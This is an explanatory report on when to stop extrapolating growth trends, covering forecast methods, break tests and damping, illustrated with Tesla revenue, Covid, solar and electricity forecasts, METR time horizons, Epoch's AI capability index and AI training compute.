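# When to Stop Extrapolating a Trend: Feedback Loops, Hyperbolic Growth and the Limits of Doubling Investment

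## What extending a trend assumes, and what a change of regime is

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by measuring how it has grown in the recent past and assuming it will keep growing in the same way. Demographers apply it to populations, economists to output and public budgets, and engineers to the price and performance of machines. The method fails when whatever drove the growth stops acting as it did before. Growth may slow because something it depends on runs short, or speed up because the growing quantity helps to produce its own further growth. World population growth has done both. Its rate rose over the centuries as the population grew, and has fallen since about 1970. Forecasters have to judge such changes before they happen, usually from data that barely show them.

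The difficulty is clearest when two smooth trends cannot both continue. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example in *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of the notes for his forecasting course. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50 percent a year from 2015 to 2020. If it kept growing at that rate, he writes, Tesla would account for more than half of the US economy by 2035. The economy was also growing steadily, by a few percent a year, and extending both trends implies that one company would crowd out most of the others.

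Steinhardt's "more than half" needs a small correction, because it holds only if the US economy stays near its 2020 size. According to TickerLeague, a website that compiles figures from Tesla's financial reports, revenue rose from $4.05 billion in 2015 to $31.54 billion in 2020, an average of 51 percent a year. Fifteen more years at 50 percent would bring it to $13.8 trillion. The White House's *Analytical Perspectives Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) projects a US gross domestic product (GDP) of $50.6 trillion in 2035, so Tesla's revenue would equal about 27 percent of GDP that year and would pass half in 2037. Revenue is also only a loose measure of a firm's share of GDP, since it includes sales abroad and the cost of parts bought from other firms.

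None of this makes the trend plausible. The spending figures for 2036 in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) imply a GDP of about $46.8 trillion, while the White House expects $53.2 trillion. Tesla would still pass half of GDP in 2037 if the lower figure is right. At 50 percent a year a quantity doubles every 20 months, so a moderate error about the size of the economy changes the date very little.

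### Extending a level and extending a change

Steinhardt uses "zeroth-order forecast" for a forecast that things will stay as they are, and "first-order forecast" for one that they will keep changing as they have been. The terms come from calculus, where a zeroth-order approximation of a curve near a point uses only the curve's height at that point, and a first-order approximation also uses its slope.

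In everyday use, a zeroth-order forecast is an average of the last three to five similar cases. A student who adds up the expected time for each problem in a homework assignment may predict seven hours, even though each of the last three assignments took between 12 and 16. The past cases are the better guide because they include the delays nobody plans for. Zeroth-order forecasts can also beat a trend line. In the figures Steinhardt lists, US deportations fell from 432,281 in 2013 to 332,227 in 2016. Extending that decline would have given a forecast of about 266,000 for 2018, while repeating the 2016 number would have come within 2 percent of the actual 337,287. Steinhardt would not trust the same method for apprehensions at the US border, which have changed rapidly in the past.

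To make a first-order forecast, a forecaster draws a straight line through the recent data points and reads future values off it. The result depends heavily on the scale of the graph. On an ordinary scale, extending the line means forecasting that the quantity will gain a fixed amount each year. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as high as the step from 100 to 1,000. A quantity that grows by 50 percent a year climbs the same distance on this scale each year and traces a straight line, so extending that line means forecasting exponential growth.

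Tesla's revenue shows how much a forecast depends on the method of extrapolation. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2020 wants to predict revenue for 2025. The zeroth-order forecast repeats the 2020 figure, $31.5 billion. Adding the average yearly gain since 2015, $5.5 billion, gives $59 billion. An exponential forecast that multiplies revenue by 1.5 each year gives $240 billion. Actual revenue in 2025 was $94.8 billion, down about 3 percent from 2024, which DW reported as the company's first annual decline in revenue. The forecast with fixed yearly gains was the closest of the three. For 2022, however, the exponential forecast was the closest, at $71 billion against an actual $81.5 billion, while fixed gains gave only $43 billion.

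A forecast also depends on which variable the forecaster extends. Steinhardt thinks most people in February 2020 would have denied that Covid case numbers would stay the same, yet they planned for a March much like February. A straight line through the logarithm of British case counts fitted badly for most of February but much better from the end of the month until mid-March, when it predicted far more cases than a line on an ordinary scale. A forecaster who had instead extended the number of free intensive-care beds would have expected hardly any change.

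A first-order forecast assumes, in the words of the statistician Rob Hyndman, that "the way the environment is changing will continue into the future". In *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, Hyndman points out that forecasters normally assume this and rarely assume an unchanging environment. The assumption is weaker than stability but still strong, and it affects a forecast's stated uncertainty as well as its central value. In *Seeing into the Future*, the econometricians Jennifer Castle and David Hendry fitted two models to the same GDP series. One held GDP to a fixed linear trend in its logarithm, and the other let random shocks permanently shift the trend's path. The fixed trend gave a much narrower range of outcomes, and Castle and Hendry warn that a forecaster who wrongly imposes such a trend will understate the uncertainty. In this case, though, almost all the outcomes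 from 1990 to 2016 fell inside the narrower range.

### Three patterns of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a given time, usually a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. This report discusses three patterns of growth, which differ in what happens to the growth rate as the quantity gets larger.

Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant, and so does the doubling time. Logistic growth begins almost exponentially, but the rate falls as the quantity nears its highest possible value, which gives the curve an S shape. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, doubling the quantity also doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve becomes infinite at a finite date. No real population or economy can become infinite,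 so the pattern must break down before that date.

The quantities in the table below all start at 100 and at first grow by 5 percent a year, compounded continuously. The logistic one has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 105.1 | 105.1 | 105.3 |
| 2 | 110.5 | 110.5 | 111.1 |
| 5 | 127.9 | 128.4 | 133.3 |
| 10 | 162 | 165 | 200 |
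| 15 | 204 | 212 | 400 |
| 19 | 242 | 259 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 506 | 739 | none (infinite at year 20) |
| 80 | 904 | 5,460 | none |

After two years, the largest gap between any two columns is about half a percent, which is less than the measurement error in many economic series. After five years, the hyperbolic quantity is still only 4 percent above the exponential one, but its growth rate has risen by a third, to 6.7 percent a year. A forecaster who suspects hyperbolic growth is therefore better off watching the growth rate than the level, although yearly growth rates in real series are noisy and the signal is usually less clear than it is here.

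A ceiling takes longer to detect. In year 10 the logistic quantity is less than 2 percent below the exponential one and still growing at 4.7 percent a year. By year 40 it has reached half its ceiling, and an exponential forecast would be too high by nearly a half. By year 80 the forecast would be too high by a factor of six. With ten years of data and ordinary noise, nobody could tell from the curve alone whether the ceiling was 1,000 or 10,000, or whether there was one at all.

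The logistic curve is also easy to overuse. Steinhardt recommends it where there is an obvious limit, as with the accuracy of a classifier, which cannot exceed 100 percent. He thinks that in many other cases growth slows but never stops. Tesla's revenue could still follow either pattern. It was $96.8 billion in 2023, $97.7 billion in 2024 and $94.8 billion in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 0.2 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). Revenue seems to have levelled off, but far below the size of the US economy or any other fixed limit.

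### Drivers and regimes

Since the early part of a curve fits all three patterns, a forecaster has to look at what produces the growth. A driver is a quantity whose growth causes part of the growth being forecast. Tesla's revenue comes mostly from cars, so it depends on the number of cars sold and the revenue per car. The company sold about 500,000 cars in 2020, according to Fortune (2021), and 1.64 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Loses EV Crown to BYD After Second Annual Sales Drop* (2026). Car sales grew by a factor of 3.3 while revenue grew by a factor of 3.0. The number of cars sold was therefore the driver that mattered, and in practice revenue could keep growing by 50% a year only if Tesla could keep increasing its number of buyers by 50% a year.

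A regime is a period in which the same factors drive growth in the same way, so one growth law describes the data. When the law changes by more than noise can explain, the series has a structural break and a new regime begins.

A change in the growth rate does not by itself make a new regime. In the table, the hyperbolic quantity grows at 5 percent a year at first and 10 percent a year ten years later, while the logistic quantity slows down, but each follows a single law throughout. Conversely, one average rate can cover very uneven years. Tesla's revenue grew by 73, 68, 83, 15 and 28 percent in the years 2016 to 2020. No year came near the 50 percent average, and the five years may not have formed a single regime.

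### Reasons to leave the baseline

The baseline trend is the forecast made by assuming that the recent growth pattern continues. There are two main reasons to depart from it.

One reason a trend can break is that its driver cannot keep growing. Steinhardt calls the resulting slowdowns saturation effects and uses Covid as an example. In early 2020, the number of cases was doubling about every 4.5 days. At that rate, a few hundred cases would have grown to cover everyone on Earth in about 25 doublings, or less than four months. Growth had to slow because the number of people left to infect was limited. He applies the same reasoning to the largest AI experiments. Their computing power grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, and at that rate they would have needed the world's whole hardware budget within six or seven years.

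A hard limit of this kind gives the latest date a trend can end, but the trend may end much sooner. Had its trend continued, Tesla would have reached the limit set by the US economy in the late 2030s, but its growth dropped to 19 percent in 2023 and 1 percent in 2024. A forecaster who calculated the limit correctly but used it to predict when the trend would end would have been wrong by more than a decade.

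The other reason is that growth has begun to feed on itself. In a feedback loop, output raises the inputs that produce more output. In the loop proposed for population, more people means more inventors, who improve technology, which lets land feed more people. A loop of this sort may push growth above an exponential baseline, towards the hyperbolic column of the table, but it doesn't have to. A savings account that earns interest on its interest is also a loop, yet at a fixed rate it grows only exponentially. A forecaster who finds a loop therefore still needs to know how strong it is.

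Steinhardt leaves open how to choose when a zeroth-order forecast of one thing contradicts a first-order forecast of another. He notes that the first-order forecast of Covid cases was right, despite the expectation that there would be no lockdowns, but guesses that the zeroth-order forecast of the US economy is sounder in the Tesla case. The two cases may differ because of which quantity affects the other. Rising case numbers caused the lockdowns, and the absence of lockdowns in February did nothing to hold the virus back, whereas the size of the economy does restrict how much one carmaker can sell. A fast trend must eventually slow if a slower-changing quantity limits it, but there is no reason to expect a slowdown from a quantity that merely responds to the trend.

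### Leaving too early and leaving too late

A forecaster can abandon a trend that still has years to run, or keep extrapolating one whose drivers have stopped. Forecasters could have made both mistakes with Tesla. In 2019 its revenue grew by only 15 percent, after three years of growth above 65 percent, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that the fast growth was over. Revenue then more than tripled in three years, growing by an average of 49 percent a year. In 2023 growth fell to 19 percent, slightly higher than in 2019, but a forecaster who waited for another recovery would have seen two years of almost no growth. Forecasters could not have distinguished the two cases from the growth rate in the slow year alone.

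Forecasts that assumed Tesla's growth would continue are easy to find. CleanTechnica's *Tesla In 2025 Bigger Than Toyota In 2017* (2018) reached the result in its title by what it called a simple extrapolation. It presented this result as a possibility that recessions, new regulations or effective competition, among other things, might upset. In 2021 the investment firm ARK published a forecast from which Fortune inferred sales of about 9 million cars in 2025. Reaching that figure from the 500,000 cars of 2020 would have required growth of 78 percent a year, well above the baseline. Even growth of 50 percent a year would have given 3.8 million cars in 2025, more than twice what Tesla delivered.

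Steinhardt believes that most people underestimate how long trends last, and the planners of February 2020 are a good example. But in early 2022 he guessed that Tesla's trend had five years left, and it lasted only one more. Revenue grew by 51 percent in 2022 and never came near that rate again. Five years of 50 percent growth would have brought revenue to about $409 billion in 2026, but Tesla took in $28 billion in the third quarter of that year. A single miss does not refute his view of people in general, but it does show that a forecaster who tries not to underestimate how long a trend will last can end up overestimating it.

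A forecaster can guard against both by taking five steps in order. First, he chooses the period and scale from which to extend the trend, and checks that the period does not span a break. Second, he splits this baseline into its drivers, because a limit usually applies to one driver rather than the whole. Third, for each driver that cannot grow indefinitely, he estimates the ceiling and when growth at the present rate would reach it. Fourth, he checks for feedback, asking whether output raises its own inputs enough to speed growth up. Finally, he combines the possible outcomes in one forecast, giving a probability that the trend continues, slows or accelerates, and a range of dates for any change.

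## Setting the baseline trend and testing it for a break

To set a baseline, a forecaster chooses the quantity to extend, plots its logarithm against time, decides which years to fit, estimates the growth rate and attaches an error range. Fitting the line is easy. Competent forecasters disagree mostly because they choose different quantities or years, and a much-cited series on artificial intelligence shows how much those choices can change the forecast.

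METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the series as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, mostly by paying people to attempt it. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a human two hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

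### Three growth rates from one series

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of tasks, and reported the doubling time of the best models' time horizon for three starting years. A doubling time of d days is equivalent to an annual growth factor of 2^(365/d).

| Years fitted | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
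| 2023 onwards | 130.8 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on these tasks. After another year of growth, the horizon would be 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 hours at the middle one and 93 hours at the fastest. All three forecasters would be extending an exponential trend through the same data.

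METR gives a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle figure. It gets such intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and runs many times and refitting the line, so they show how much the estimate might change with a different sample of tasks. They don't account for the choice of starting year, which matters more here. A forecaster can account for that choice by fitting the line from several starting years and including the spread between the results in the error range.

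No rule determines the right baseline period. A long period averages out noise but may mix two regimes, while a short one may fall entirely within the current regime and rest on only a few data points. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR had only six data points when it first suggested in 2025 that progress might have sped up the year before. The post accepted the faster rate once the January figures came out, but expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

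The trend had not slowed much by the autumn. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

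That allows a rough check. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the three rates give about 14, 24 and 49 hours by then. A working week is about 40 hours, so the line fitted to the fewest years came closest. This is weak evidence, because "about a week" is a round figure, METR had changed its tasks again, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

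### When the measure is the problem

Changing the tasks can alter the measured trend even if the models stay the same. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set of 228 tasks, it was 131 days, because the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

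Errors that affect every model alike do much less harm, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

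Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may also be unequal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easier range around 2024, which could explain some of the apparent speed-up, but hardly all of it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily in that part of the scale.

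METR's test has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Results near that limit also depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. When METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent. An error of that size is tolerable in a fast trend, since at a doubling time of 89 days it amounts to about a month of progress. The 16-hour limit is a bigger problem. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the fastest of the three trends passes 16 hours in April 2026 and the slowest in October, so analysts could no longer use the test to distinguish the trends just as their forecasts were diverging. If the measured horizon had flattened in the summer of 2026, nobody could have known whether progress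 had stopped or the test had run out of difficult tasks.

A forecaster who wants to know what AI systems can do at work may need a different measure. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the tasks required a model to operate a computer by sight. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI's coding agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take an OpenAI employee two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. A 50% horizon on that work would be a few hours at most, far short of a working week. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle at 80 percent reliability also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart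 imply. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so its figures do not track a fixed set of work either.

### How forecast errors grow with distance

The error range around an extrapolated trend should widen the further ahead the forecast goes. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the costs of 53 technologies to work out how quickly it should widen. They treated the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock that later years do not undo.

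The best estimate of the drift is then the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last points of the period. If the forecaster has *m* yearly changes to work from, the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, and the forecast is for τ years ahead, the variance of the error in the logarithm is

**K² × (τ + τ²/m).**

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up one year at a time. The second comes from error in the estimated yearly drift. That error repeats in every year of the forecast, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of the forecast's length. The second term exceeds the first once the forecast covers more years than the data.

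If shocks are about 15 percent a year and the record has only five yearly changes, one standard deviation of forecast error is a factor of about 1.2 after one year, 1.6 after five and 2.3 after ten. With twenty yearly changes, the ten-year figure falls to 1.8. Even an unlimited record would leave a factor of 1.6, because future shocks would remain. A forecaster who has to estimate *K* from the same short record should widen the range further. With five changes, estimating *K* doubles the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*.

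Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. They allowed successive shocks to be correlated, since a run of good or bad years makes the errors larger than independent shocks would. When they rescaled the errors by the formula, the errors for many technologies and forecast horizons followed a single distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the experience of other technologies to judge how wrong a forecast for a new one is likely to be.

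A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this time trend with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. Wright's law did only slightly better, so knowing more about the cause of the decline helped little. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

The error formula still assumes that drift is constant. It accounts for random variation within a regime and for error in estimating that regime's growth rate, but not for the possibility that the regime ends.

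### Letting the trend fade

Business forecasters allow for that with a damped trend, in which they multiply the expected growth by a fraction φ, a little below 1, for each further step ahead. If the latest growth per period is *b*, the forecast for *h* periods ahead adds *b* × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) to the current level. This gives the ordinary trend line when φ is 1, and Steinhardt's zeroth-order forecast, in which nothing changes, when φ is 0.

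Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed the method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985) and tested it on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition organised by Spyros Makridakis. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the undamped trend, especially far ahead, and in later competitions it remained a benchmark that was hard to beat even with more elaborate methods. *Why the damped trend works* (2011) attributes part of this success to the method's flexibility. Fitting often sets φ or another parameter to an extreme value, so the forecast is nearly a straight line for a steady series and has almost no trend for an erratic one.

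McKenzie and Gardner also gave a reason for damping that fits the idea of regimes. If the current growth continues each period with probability φ and otherwise stops for good, the chance that it is still running after *h* periods is φʰ. The expected growth in that period is therefore *b* × φʰ, which is the damped forecast. In most individual futures, growth runs at full speed and then ends. The forecast fades because it averages over the possible end dates.

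Forecasts of Tesla's revenue depend heavily on φ. The undamped forecast from 2020 gives $240 billion for 2025. Damping the logarithmic growth with φ at 0.9 gives $141 billion, and 0.8 gives $94 billion, almost exactly what Tesla took in. But 0.8 also gives only $56 billion for 2022, when actual revenue was $81.5 billion. A forecaster in 2020 could not have known which value would turn out best, and a typical value from thousands of business series is only a reasonable place to start.

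### Testing for a break

A forecaster may suspect that a trend has already broken. The standard test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares a single line fitted to the whole series with separate lines fitted before and after a given date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test is whether they reduce the squared errors by more than chance would, given the extra parameters. The F-statistic is the reduction in squared error per extra parameter, divided by the two-line fit's remaining squared error per degree of freedom.

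The test is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the series, for instance because a law changed that year. Most people notice a bend and test for a break there, which amounts to trying every date and reporting the best. Twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates overlap, so the search raises the false alarm rate by less than this, but still by a lot. Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 how much stricter the threshold must be. For a change in one coefficient in a long series, the test statistic must exceed about 8.7 if the forecaster has searched the middle 70 percent of the dates, compared with 3.8 if the date was fixed beforehand.

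In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure divides the series into the segments that leave the smallest squared error, then tests whether each added break improves the fit by more than a search through noise would. Each segment must contain a minimum share of the data, often 15 percent, so the procedure can't detect a break in the last few years, which are usually the years a forecaster cares about.

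Tests on short series are also likely to miss a real break. For example, suppose a quantity's yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around its average, and the average falls by 2 points. With ten years of data before the change and three after, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.3 points. A test for a break at a known date would miss the change about two times in three. If the date were instead chosen by searching the data, the test would need a stricter threshold and would miss the change about nine times in ten. Failing to find a break in such a series is therefore very weak evidence that the old trend continues.

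### The speed-up in Epoch's index

Both difficulties arise with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one score. Its scale has no natural unit, and the best score has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, so a forecaster would extend the trend without taking logarithms.

To look for a break, Epoch fitted two straight lines, joined at a break date, to the 17 models that set new records between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 break dates it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

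Epoch compared the broken line with a single line on AIC and BIC, two scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, where lower is better. The broken line reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. When Epoch redrew the data at random 2,000 times, the broken line had the lower AIC in 90 percent of cases and the lower BIC in about 80 percent. Across the redrawn data, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times and its date from March 2023 to August 2024.

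These scores treat the break date as one more ordinary parameter, so they penalize the search over 5,000 possible dates too lightly. The AIC values imply that the break reduced the squared error by about 42 percent, equivalent to an F-statistic of about 10 if the date had been known. That is well above 4.6, the threshold for a known date with so few points, but only slightly above Andrews's threshold of 8.7. Andrews's threshold is also only a rough guide here, because it assumes a long series and a different kind of change. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore good, but weaker than the comparison of slopes suggests.

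Epoch found independent support when it ran the same analysis on METR's time horizons, which showed a 40 percent acceleration, though it dated this to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its prediction errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the exercise. Growth had accelerated on three of the four measures, including the index and the time horizon. The fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, followed one straight line, but it had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, too little for a reliable test.

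The best of the three descriptions used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The difference matters a lot to a forecaster because the rate stays at its new value after a single break but keeps rising on a smooth curve. Epoch noted in its article on the index's method that searching for one break date works better for sudden accelerations than for gradual ones.

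Later data so far favour a single step up in the rate. Figures compiled by Epoch AI in September 2026 show the record score on the index rising in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The baseline for the index is therefore about 14 points a year, and a forecaster who still used the pre-2024 rate would predict half the progress observed.

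The choice of comparison period also affects estimates of a possible further speed-up. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of this to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is only a return to normal. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

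### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

Anticipating a slowdown is harder than detecting a break. On a logistic curve, the growth rate equals its early value multiplied by (1 − level/ceiling), so a forecaster can calculate the ceiling from how far growth has slowed. Suppose a quantity grew at 5 percent a year when it was very small and has now reached 100. If it is now growing at 4.8 percent, the ceiling is 2,500. At 4.9 percent the ceiling is 5,000, and at 5.0 percent there is no sign of one. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore double the estimate, and few real series are good enough to measure growth that precisely.

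METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, partly because small differences in the early data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". It also sees no sign yet that growth has slowed.

Mario Castro and colleagues studied the same problem in epidemics in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (2020). They fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's Covid outbreak. While cases were still rising, even a visible slowdown in new infections was not enough to predict when they would peak, or whether the lockdown was strict enough to make them peak at all. Parameter values that fit the past data equally well produced very different forecasts. Artificial data without any error gave the same spread of forecasts, so better case counts would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues concluded that forecasters could make reliable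 predictions for a short period but could give only probabilities beyond it.

But the date of the turning point is less sensitive than the ceiling. In the example above, the quantity reaches half its ceiling after 64 years if the ceiling is 2,500 and after 78 years if it is 5,000. Doubling the ceiling delays the turning point by only about one doubling time. For a fast trend, a rough estimate of the ceiling from outside the series may therefore be enough, as the size of the US economy was in the Tesla example.

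### Solar panels and electricity demand

Two energy forecasts went wrong in opposite directions. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2010* projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that figure in early 2015 and had about 2,200 gigawatts, twelve times as much, by the end of 2024. The projection implied adding about 10 gigawatts a year, although builders had added about 17 in 2010 alone. For years afterward, the agency kept projecting that yearly additions would stay near their current level, even as they were climbing. It presents its projections as scenarios of where government policies lead, rather than as forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

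A simple exponential forecast would have been more accurate. Capacity grew from roughly 1.3 gigawatts in 2000 to 40 in 2010, or about 41 percent a year. Extending that rate gives nearly 5,000 gigawatts for 2024, too high by a factor of 2.2. Growth slowed to an average of about 33 percent a year after 2010, but it never came close to slowing to the steady yearly additions the agency projected.

American utilities in the 1970s made the opposite mistake. Electricity sales had grown by about 7 percent a year through the 1960s, doubling each decade, and the industry planned its power stations assuming this would continue. The US Energy Information Administration records sales of 1,713 billion kilowatt-hours in 1973. Growth of 7 percent a year would have raised that to 3,370 billion in 1983, but actual sales that year were 2,151 billion, so the trend forecast was 57 percent too high. Sales did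 not reach the forecast level until 2000. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred nuclear reactors.

The planners did respond, but slowly. Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck traced the ten-year forecasts of the industry's reliability council in *The NERC Fan* (1985). The predicted growth rate fell from over 7 percent a year in 1974 to about 3 percent in the early 1980s. It dropped a little with each edition, so the forecasts spread out like a fan on a graph. The planners had some excuse, because sales dipped in 1974 but grew by about 6 percent in 1976, much as Tesla's growth recovered after its weak year in 2019.

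No single amount of damping would have worked for both forecasts. Damping growth with φ at 0.9 a year lowers the electricity forecast to about 2,550 billion kilowatt-hours, only 18 percent too high. But it also lowers the solar forecast to about 430 gigawatts, which is a fifth of the actual figure and further off than the plain exponential forecast. Prices would have been a better guide than either curve. The real price of electricity in the United States had fallen for decades but began to rise in the early 1970s, which removed one of the main reasons for demand to grow so quickly. The price of solar panels, by contrast, kept falling as manufacturers built more of them.

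## Splitting the trend into its drivers

A forecaster can look for the causes of a trend systematically by writing the quantity as a product of its drivers. If Q = A × B × C, the logarithm of Q is the sum of the other three logarithms, so

**growth of Q = growth of A + growth of B + growth of C,**

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm. Small percentages add almost exactly. If a shop has 2 percent more customers and each spends 3 percent more, its revenue rises by about 5 percent. Growth of 40 and 50 percent, however, combines to 110 percent, so for fast trends the forecaster has to add logarithms. He then asks whether each driver can keep growing at its recent rate, and adds up only the growth he still expects.

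### The drivers of training compute

An AI model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations its developer uses to train it. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the training run. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each of these three drivers for the largest models since 2018.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval | Yearly change in logarithm |
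|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 0.52 |
| Length of training | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 0.43 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17-fold | 3.74 to 4.62 | 1.43 |

The three drivers' annual growth factors multiply to 3.65, somewhat less than the 4.17 measured directly. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, because it knows the number of chips for some models and the training time for others. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Forecasters should always compare the product of the drivers with the measured trend, since a large gap may mean they have left one out.

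Longer training runs accounted for about a third of the growth, and they are the driver with the clearest limit. Suppose that better chips and algorithms raise the value of an hour of training at a continuous rate *g*, and that a run must use the chips and algorithms available when it began. A developer who must finish by a fixed date can start early and train for longer, or wait and train with better tools. The total value of a run of *L* years is then proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips improves 1.35-fold, *g* is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months (with an interval of 6 to 14 months). Epoch expected the largest language models to reach the limit around May 2027, but possibly as early as 2025 or as late as 2029.

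In the 2025 podcast *AI in 2040*, Epoch researchers Sevilla and Edelman also gave a commercial reason to limit the length of training runs. A developer has to adapt a model and turn it into a product after the main run, and does not want to wait six months before starting. They took training compute to be growing about fivefold a year, and expected 2.5- to 3-fold growth once runs stop getting longer. Their range fits the slower trend in the table better, since 4.17 divided by 1.53 is 2.7, while 5 divided by 1.53 is 3.3. Either way, the effect on a long forecast is large. Over five years, fivefold growth multiplies compute by 3,125, while 2.7-fold growth multiplies it by about 143.

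Training compute also equals the money spent on a run times the operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. If price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, computing power grows about fourfold, though the spending covers running models for customers as well as training them. Longer runs cost more, so this split hides the limit on their length inside the spending figure. The split into chips, speed and time similarly hides the limit on a company's budget. Forecasters need a split in which the limit they suspect applies to a single driver.

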